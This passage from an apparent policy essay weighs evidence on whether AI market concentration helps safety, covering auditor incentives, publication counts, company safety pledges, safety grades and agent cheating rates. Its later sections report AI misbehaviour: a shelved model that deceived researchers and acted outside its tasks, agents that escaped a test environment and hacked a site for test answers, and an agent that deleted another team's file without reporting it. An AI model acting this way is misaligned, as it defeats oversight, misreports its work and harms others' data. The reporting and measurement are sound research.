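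In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly put about half of 473 factories under new auditing rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were closer to the repeat measurements.

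Under the old rules, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory meeting the standard, and suspiciously many readings were just below the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by 80 per cent. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from picking more honest auditors. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had a reason to cut emissions because the regulator punished serious violations and could now believe the reports.

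The experiment by Duflo and colleagues provides the strongest evidence from these industries, because they randomly chose which factories came under the new rules. It can't show which of the changes mattered most, because they were introduced together. Choosing auditors at random would probably do little if the auditors still couldn't afford to take measurements.

Barahona and colleagues suggest a similar approach for Chile, where the government could give each area a single testing company or keep several and assign each driver to one of them. Either way, a station would no longer lose customers by being honest. A regulator can therefore remove the pressure to be lenient without reducing the number of firms.

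### What AI customers want

Fixed prices alone do not ensure that competition improves safety, because firms still compete on whatever else their customers want. When New York fixed the price of an emissions test and England fixed the price of an operation, drivers wanted to pass the test and patients wanted to get well, and firms competed on those things.

The reactors don't fit the rule either. Electricity buyers can't tell which reactor is safer, and prices were not fixed, yet safety didn't get worse. Owners still had a reason to avoid incidents because shutdowns cost them a lot of money. Competition seems safest when failure is expensive for the buyer or the seller, and most dangerous when the harm falls on someone else, which agrees with the race models.

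AI resembles different industries depending on the risk. Where customers can notice a model's mistakes and switch suppliers, competition should encourage reliability, roughly as it did in English hospitals after 2006. But AI companies also compete on price, and customers can compare prices and speed much more easily than rare failures, which is closer to the situation in English hospitals in the 1990s.

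For misuse, the emissions tests are a better comparison. Many users dislike a model that refuses requests, and some want help to do harm. A company that relaxes its safeguards may win these users while other people are harmed. If AI followed the Chilean pattern, going from five leading developers to four would hardly reduce this pressure, because most of the damage there came with the second competitor. Only a monopoly would avoid the pressure, and a monopolist would have less reason to make its model reliable.

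A catastrophe caused by AI would be more like a nuclear accident, but two of the safeguards that protect the public from unsafe reactors are weaker in AI. A minor incident can shut a reactor for months, but it rarely forces an AI developer to withdraw its model for that long. No regulator inspects AI developers as closely as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects reactors. An AI company therefore has less to lose by ignoring small warnings than a reactor owner does.

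All of these studies measure how well people apply existing methods. A more honest garage, for example, doesn't invent a better exhaust test. Much of AI safety research involves looking for methods that don't exist yet, and evidence from these industries can't show whether more or fewer firms would find them sooner. The studies are more relevant to evaluation, where someone has to report honestly whether a model is dangerous.

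A law that requires AI developers to hire auditors but lets the developers choose and pay them would recreate the system that failed in Gujarat. Concentration could make the problem worse. A Gujarat auditor who annoyed one factory could look for work at hundreds of others, but a company that specialises in testing frontier models has only a handful of possible clients, and losing one could ruin it. Paying testers from a common pool and assigning them to developers would remove much of the pressure to please clients, and should be fairly easy to organise with so few developers.

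## Publication data on who does AI safety research, and on what

Published papers on AI safety are more direct evidence about the field than comparisons with hospitals or telephone monopolies, because they show who does the research and which problems they choose. University researchers write most of the papers, but papers from a few companies get most of the citations. Every count leaves out research that companies don't publish.

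### Five companies and six universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and the rest from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. To find the safety papers, they searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", then had a language model check the matches. That left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a language model sorted into eight categories.

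Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, which splits the credit among the institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the universities produced 438 safety papers and the companies 255. Safety made up about 16 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 per cent of the universities'.

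The companies' papers had far more influence, at least as measured by citations. These are the figures for all generative AI research:

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

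For safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the universities. Even among papers on similar topics, a company paper had about a 9 per cent chance of being in the most-cited 1 per cent, compared with 2 per cent or less for a university paper.

The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release. Universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues had two language models classify the testing papers, and the models classed only 15 to 35 per cent as dealing substantially with systems in use. That share was about the same for companies and universities.

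Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, false answers and copyright. They found 67 company papers (4 per cent) and 217 university papers (6 per cent). None dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of deployed systems.

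The companies don't look much worse than the universities, though, which have no chatbot business to protect. Most of the difference comes from medicine and misinformation, which each account for about 1.5 per cent of university papers and 0.5 to 0.6 per cent of company papers. Accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, accounts for 1.6 per cent of company papers and 0.8 per cent of university papers. That fits the companies' incentives, since customers notice wrong answers.

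The keyword search was also crude. It looked for medical papers using words like "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper that mentioned only patients. It counted any paper containing "financial" as high-stakes, although only 18 per cent of the finance papers were about safety. The 4 and 6 per cent are therefore rough estimates of how often researchers mention these subjects, and they don't reliably show how much researchers study the dangers.

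Whether the tilt towards alignment is a fault depends on which risks matter most. Strauss and colleagues blame the tilt partly on commercial motives and partly on a preoccupation with existential risk. Someone who thinks loss of control is the greatest danger would want most of the work done before release. But if models can recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues report, researchers also need to watch how models behave in real use.

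### What the counts miss

Citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to quality. According to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), AI articles with company authors get about twice as many citations as those without, which means that much of the companies' citation advantage is unrelated to safety. A paper that introduces a popular model will also be cited by people who only use the model.

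A few famous papers can dominate the citation totals, and one seems to be missing from Strauss and colleagues' data. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions has about 13,000 citations, almost three-quarters as many as they count for all of OpenAI's research. They also didn't search Meta's website, and 92 papers had no abstract. Most of these gaps make the companies look less influential than they are.

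Paper counts don't measure the amount of work behind each publication, so a short blog post can count the same as a year's work by twenty people. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes this as the biggest flaw in its method.

Unpublished work is a more serious gap. Google DeepMind's output in the database fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and journalists have reported that the company holds back some research for competitive reasons. But the counts for Microsoft and three of the universities fell too, so the drop may also have another cause. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies keep usage records private partly because the records could help someone sue them. If so, companies may study deployed systems much more than their papers show, but outsiders can't check or build on that work.

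### Topics that companies favour

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked more closely at technical research in an older count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into topics. They also asked whether work on each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. The most common topic was training models on human feedback, which makes chatbots both less offensive and more helpful.

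They expected companies to keep neglecting three topics:

- Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. The results could prompt new regulation, and a company that knows about a danger is easier to sue.
- Multi-agent safety concerns harm that arises when AI systems interact. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to say who is to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it.
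- Safety by design means building a different kind of AI that is easier to prove safe. Such systems might be less capable, at least at first.

If only commercial incentives caused this neglect, outside researchers should do much more on these topics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, allows a rough check. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a language model classified all 55,794 papers at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019. It counted 2,328 as safety papers. The table groups their topics to match those of Delaney and colleagues as closely as possible:

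| Topic | Three companies, 2022–24 | Conferences, 2019–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback, and oversight of models | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Resistance to attacks and unusual inputs | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% | 2% |
| Safety by design and related theory | 3% | 1% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 2% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0% | 0.4% |

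Feedback and interpretability, the companies' two largest topics, made up 63 per cent of their papers and 55 per cent of the conference papers. The companies' research was somewhat narrower, but outside research concentrated on mostly the same topics and had mostly the same gaps. Some of the gaps are probably smaller than they look, because much safety research appears only as preprints or blog posts.

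The company figures are also incomplete. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the count, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind pointed out that the count missed about half of his company's interpretability work from those years. Oscar Delaney replied that the missing papers were not on the company's website and lacked the right keywords in their titles. Adding them would raise interpretability's share but would not fill any of the gaps.

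### Universities, independent institutes and China

The conference data also show how much safety research happens outside the frontier companies. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Safety's share of all papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent.

MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, led 48 of the papers. Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. The counting rule favoured Mila over companies. Google DeepMind contributed to 107 papers, OpenAI to 74 and Anthropic to 51, including papers that others led. Even if none of these overlapped, the three companies would have contributed to only about a tenth of the total.

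Most of the recent growth came from researchers with no known link to a specialised safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text had such a link. The field is therefore much less concentrated than the market for frontier models. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post, safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to judging the field by number of papers. He still thought outside research had probably contributed more to safety in total than research at the companies.

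The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, has made a much broader count. Its *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese one. Output grew by 365 per cent in China over the period and by 66 per cent in the United States. Carnegie Mellon had the most articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), a state body. Google had the most of any company (363), less than 1 per cent of the world total. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are also among the top ten companies.

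OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in that top ten, so each had fewer articles than Baidu's 76. This doesn't show that Baidu matters more to AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the count uses a very broad definition of safety, relies on a model that sometimes includes irrelevant articles, and omits articles published only in Chinese. The count shows that many people around the world work on something related to AI safety, but it gives little information about who works on the hardest problems.

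### Range of approaches in AI research

Data on AI research as a whole go back further. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that 21 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and almost 70 per cent in 2020. By 2021, industry's models were on average 29 times larger than universities' models.

Industry's lead in building models has since grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 to companies and one to a university. But companies wrote only 11.5 per cent of AI publications in 2024. Among each year's 100 most-cited publications, the number from industry, excluding joint papers with universities, fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Including joint papers, Google contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, as many as Stanford.

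Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) found in *A narrowing of AI research?* that the variety of topics in AI research had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less varied and more influential than university research. Company researchers specialised in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. They did less work on other methods, social and ethical questions, and applications such as health care.

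Deep learning then produced today's frontier models, so the specialisation succeeded in advancing capability. That success is less reassuring about safety, because a method can become dominant by making models more capable even if nobody can reliably check what those models will do. The alternatives it displaced may have been easier to check.

The comparison can't show that companies caused the narrowing, because they may have hired people who already worked on deep learning. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) examined 20,549 papers from two conferences and found that the 1,919 joint papers by company and university researchers differed little in content from the rest. This is some evidence that companies don't pull their academic partners towards different topics, but the papers would also look similar if companies had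 already influenced the whole field.

Variety also helps less when researchers ignore each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety, including work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, with 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences. A language model scored how far each paper discussed the other field's concerns and combined them with those of its own field. It classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as essentially not engaging with the other field. Some separation protects independent thinking, but this much probably means that people solve the same problem twice.

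### Researchers leaving universities

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American census records of their jobs and pay. Industry employed 48 per cent of them in 2001 and 68 per cent in 2019. In 2021 the best-paid 1 per cent in industry earned $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1 per cent in universities (in 2015 dollars). Meta has since reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*).

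Researchers who moved permanently to industry published 65 per cent fewer papers a year. Their patents rose by 530 per cent, but from a very low base, and their chance of patenting anything rose by only 6 percentage points. The increase in moves came mainly from young researchers joining firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Those firms include Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

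To test whether success itself draws researchers into industry, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar researchers whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. They estimate that such moves reduce public AI research by about 1,000 papers a year. That is about 0.4% of the roughly 258,000 AI publications that Stanford HAI counted for 2024, but the firms are probably hiring people whose papers are better than average.

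*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2025) also reports that researchers' published work tends to become less original after they move to a company. This doesn't prove that companies make researchers less creative, because companies hire people after unusual successes, which are hard to repeat, and may keep the most original results secret.

These studies cover AI researchers in general. A safety researcher who joins a company may well get more done, because they have more computing power and a chance to change the product, but they lose openness and independence. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) worry that universities are losing the people who could help society govern what the labs build.

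### Three approaches or one

Trying different approaches to a safety problem could raise the chance of solving it. If three laboratories try different approaches, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 49 per cent. If all three follow the same approach and their extra effort doesn't improve it, the chance is only 20 per cent.

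This advantage can disappear if the approaches have to share one budget. If a third of the money gives each approach a third of the chance of success, that chance is about 7 per cent. The chance that at least one works is then 19 per cent, slightly worse than spending everything on one approach. But research often has diminishing returns, because people try the most promising experiments first. If a third of the money gives each approach a 12 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 32 per cent. However, an experiment that requires training a frontier model may be impossible with a third of the money.

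The approaches also have to rest on different assumptions. Suppose all three rely on one that has a 25 per cent chance of being true, such as that a model's written reasoning reveals its real aims. Each approach has an 80 per cent chance of working if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. Each still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 25 per cent, compared with 49 per cent if they were independent.

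Someone must then work out which approach has succeeded. A developer that can't tell and picks one of the three at random is back to a 20 per cent chance of success. Better evaluation is therefore worth more when there are more approaches.

A giant firm could fund all three approaches itself, but the published work is mixed on whether such firms do. The three companies that Delaney and colleagues studied covered most topics but put nearly two-thirds of their papers into two of them. Bell Labs had money for almost anything, yet inventors tried a wider range of approaches after the breakup. Teams inside one company also share managers, models and deadlines, so they are more likely to share mistaken assumptions.

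Having several separate firms doesn't guarantee variety in safety research, because the leading developers train similar models in similar ways and hire from the same small group of people. A merger between two of them might therefore reduce variety less than the loss of a few university groups working on other topics.

### Questions that need frontier models

Companies may lead safety research because some of the questions need frontier models. Nobody can test a dangerous ability in a model too weak to have it, and Chandar and Frazier note that laboratory staff use models months before the public does. Consistent with this, tests for dangerous abilities made up 11 per cent of the companies' papers but only 2 per cent of the conference papers. Other researchers may cite the companies so often because they can't get these results anywhere else.

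Access to frontier models explains only part of what companies publish. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models, and that the work suits universities well, yet interpretability made up about a quarter of the companies' papers. Only the companies have full records of how hundreds of millions of people use their systems. If they specialised in research that nobody else could do, the effects of deployed models would be one of their main subjects, but they publish very little about those effects. Commercial and legal incentives explain that gap better than access to frontier models does.

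Delaney and colleagues suggest that governments and charities should fund research approaches that companies are not already pursuing. The British government's research agency ARIA has done this with £59 million for work on AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically. That is a large sum for a university department, but about 1 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

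## What large AI companies have spent, promised and done

Large companies' money helps safety research only if they spend it on safety. Their budgets, promises and release decisions show what they will give up for safety more clearly than their papers do. The leading developers have paid for safety work that few others could do, and in 2026 OpenAI shelved a model after poor results in safety tests. But the leading developers have also weakened their promises to stop when a model becomes dangerous.

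### Safety budgets

Developers publish very little about their safety spending. Denain and Wu estimated OpenAI's total spending on research computing, but outsiders don't know what share of it goes to safety. Staff numbers are scarce too. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that about 16 people there still worked on AGI safety, down from about 30. That is an old estimate from someone who had left because of safety concerns.

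Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, gives one of the few official figures. Anthropic expected its stricter security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. They would mainly work to prevent theft of its models, which reduces risk but isn't what most people mean by safety research. An earlier version of the policy also specified 1 per cent of computing power for drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 and told testers to match the effort they would expect from attackers.

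OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives an idea of the gap in access to AI between the company's researchers and outsiders. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. In December 2023, OpenAI offered graduate students working on safety a one-year fellowship that included $75,000 for computing and research costs, which would last 31 working days at the median researcher's rate. It also offered outside groups grants of $100,000 to $2 million, the largest of which would cover that level of use for about three researchers for a year.

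The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, and in 2023 nobody ran large teams of AI agents. The median also covers all of OpenAI's researchers, so it doesn't show what a safety researcher gets. Still, outside researchers with ordinary grants clearly can't work the same way.

Some safety work needs a frontier developer. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, including classifiers. These are AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. A university could build such a classifier for an open-weight model, but only a company that serves a popular model can run one on all its traffic and see how often it blocks harmless requests.

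OpenAI also monitors its agents widely for signs of misalignment, including the agents it uses internally. The LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports that this takes substantial computing power. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Researchers needed access to the unreleased model to test protections against that ability before the September release.

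Money has been less useful where safety research can't keep up with new models. Anthropic (2026) describes supporting an extensive laboratory trial to test whether its models made biological weapons easier to produce. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the study ended. A bigger budget might have paid for a larger trial, but the company would have had to release models more slowly to get the answer in time.

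### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to use over four years.

That was a fixed amount, so even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as OpenAI grew. If a company's computing power quadruples every year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, a fifth of this year's total would equal 5 per cent of next year's and 1.25 per cent of the year after's.

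Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. The pledge included no yearly schedule, and OpenAI did not publish how much computing power the team used, so outsiders could not check this.

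This weakens the argument that giant firms can afford safety research. A safety team inside a large company competes with product teams for chips, and a larger total does not guarantee that the safety team gets the chips it needs. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue similar work. Under a monopoly, there would have been no other frontier developer to join.

In February 2026, OpenAI broke up another safety group, which had existed since about September 2024. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reports that the company gave the members other roles and made their leader its "chief futurist". The members may have continued the same work elsewhere in the company, but outsiders can more easily follow a named team with a publicly stated purpose.

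### When Anthropic would delay

Anthropic made the best-known promise to slow down. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

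The May 2025 version was more exact. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed the third level of security, and that security was not ready, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

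Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, reversed the default. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, and only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- If it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", Anthropic will wait until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
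- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, Anthropic will wait until its own protection is at least as good.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind. It made explicit in April 2026 that it can still choose to, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The July version also clarified the threshold for counting a model as highly capable. Anthropic does not consider the threshold crossed if the overall pace of AI progress is steady or falling, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. AI could therefore do most AI research work without triggering either promise.

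Anthropic gives several reasons for the February change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Politicians had turned to competitiveness and growth. The highest safety levels might also be impossible for one company to reach, and Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND's finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

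The obstacles Anthropic describes are rivals, weak tests and slow governments, not a lack of money. It reports that it put the third level of safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost. A larger budget would help only with the tests.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying instead on its own judgement that a model's benefits exceed its risks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, welcome Anthropic's honesty about what one company can do but fear that others will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

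Readers also disagreed about how much Anthropic had promised. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter conceded that an earlier description of such commitments did not explicitly mention a company pausing on its own, but thought it would be strange to infer an exception for when others carried on. The 2025 footnote shows that Anthropic did have an exception for careless rivals, but under that version it had to pause unless it invoked the exception. Now it has to pause only if one of the two conditions holds.

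Anthropic had also loosened some rules earlier, after failing to meet them. Anthropic (2026) lists the shortfalls from the policy's first year. One set of tests was three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area the tests weren't designed to leave the required safety margin. The next version extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic's explanation, that frequent deadlines had left less time to improve the tests, is plausible. But the company wrote the rules, judged whether it had met them and then changed them, so outsiders had to trust its reasons.

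Other developers have also loosened their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause.

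Anthropic's new conditions support part of the case for concentration. A company with fewer rivals would more easily gain a clear lead and would have fewer competitors' safeguards to check. This matches the race models, in which a leader with a larger margin takes more care. But the best models from several American developers are now close in capability, so Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead. Anthropic has also only said what it would do, and a company that believes it would use a lead responsibly has another reason to race for one.

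Anthropic's promise became less strict as the company grew. Anthropic now spends over twenty times as much on computing in a quarter as it did in all of 2023, when it made the stricter promise. That promise was easier to make then because the company's models were much further from the dangerous thresholds.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

The clearest case of restraint came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive researchers and act outside its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited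 by Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

OpenAI could wait fairly comfortably because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two related models, Sol and Luna, the week before the announcement. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, so customers had a very strong model in the meantime and waited perhaps a month longer for a better one.

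Whether a smaller firm could have done the same depends mainly on what else it had to sell. If a better model would raise revenue by 5 per cent, delaying it by six weeks would cost Anthropic, with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, about $390 million. A company a hundredth of that size would lose about $3.9 million, the same proportion of its income. It could bear the delay if it already had a competitive product and enough cash, but a start-up that shelved its only competitive model might not survive.

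Abandoning a training run could also hurt a small developer more than a large one. MiniMax puts a larger share of its research computing into final training runs than OpenAI does, so losing a year's main run would waste a larger share of its budget. A developer may be able to limit the loss by retraining part of a failed model instead of starting again.

OpenAI held back while its rivals were close, which the simplest race models would not predict. But it also had commercial reasons for caution, since businesses don't want agents that deceive them or exceed their instructions. In July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.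 Another incident like that could have hurt OpenAI more than a few weeks' delay would. Its position was similar to that of the nuclear companies for which an accident meant an expensive shutdown.

OpenAI also based the decision on its own tests and standards, and outsiders could not examine the model to see how far it fell short. They are more likely to hear about a model that a company shelves than about worrying results that it tolerates. One public case of restraint therefore can't show how often large developers put safety first.

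### Safety grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. It uses American school grades, which run from 4.3 points for an A+ to 0 for an F. Existential safety here means preparing to control future AI systems that could match or exceed people. These are the overall scores and four of the areas:

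| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | F | D |
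| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | D- |

The four developers with the most computing power, by Epoch AI's estimates, have the four best scores, which is some evidence in favour of large firms. But Anthropic scores highest with less computing power than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and xAI (listed as SpaceXAI in Epoch AI's figures) scores lower than Z.ai despite having far more. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also got better grades than Meta on current harms.

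Among the five American developers, the rankings by computing power and safety score have a correlation of 0.7, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only five companies, random rankings would agree at least that closely about 12 per cent of the time. Even if the relationship is real, it could have another explanation, such as large companies having more staff to write safety frameworks and answer questions. Chinese and European companies also work under different laws and customs.

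The index also favors disclosure, with ten indicators on information sharing, more than in any other area, so a company that does careful work in private will score poorly. That is reasonable if the aim is research that others can use, but it makes the index a poor measure of how much safety work companies do. The institute's campaigning may also influence its choice of indicators, and others could reasonably weight them differently.

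The companies with the most money and access to the best models got no better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers their preparations to control much more powerful systems. Of the eight developers that the institute had also graded in its winter 2025 edition, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower overall grades this time, and only Meta improved.

### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security start-up Gray Swan, measures how AI models behave rather than what companies publish. Gray Swan tested how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent cheats if it finds a way to score well without doing the job properly, or if it crosses a boundary along the way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared file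 store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeated each variant five times and averaged the results. It kept the test items private so that developers could not train on them. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
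| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The small differences between the top models mean little. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others would score 4 per cent. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, but not for the gap between 8 and 51 per cent.

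Google's results are the most useful for judging the effect of company size, because the same company made all three models. Its highest cheating rate is almost eight times its lowest. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation, so Google may have reduced the problem since. But Gray Swan dates the two Gemini 4 models less than a week apart, and one cheated more than twice as often as the other. Google's total resources can't explain that difference. How it trained each model, and how much care it took with the cheaper ones, probably matter more.

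InternetUA reports that models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst of the open-weight models, though two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did even worse. Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world, so a lack of money can't explain its poor result. The published results include no small closed developer, so it is hard to tell whether any apparent advantage of large closed developers over small open ones comes from their size or from keeping their models' trained parameters private.

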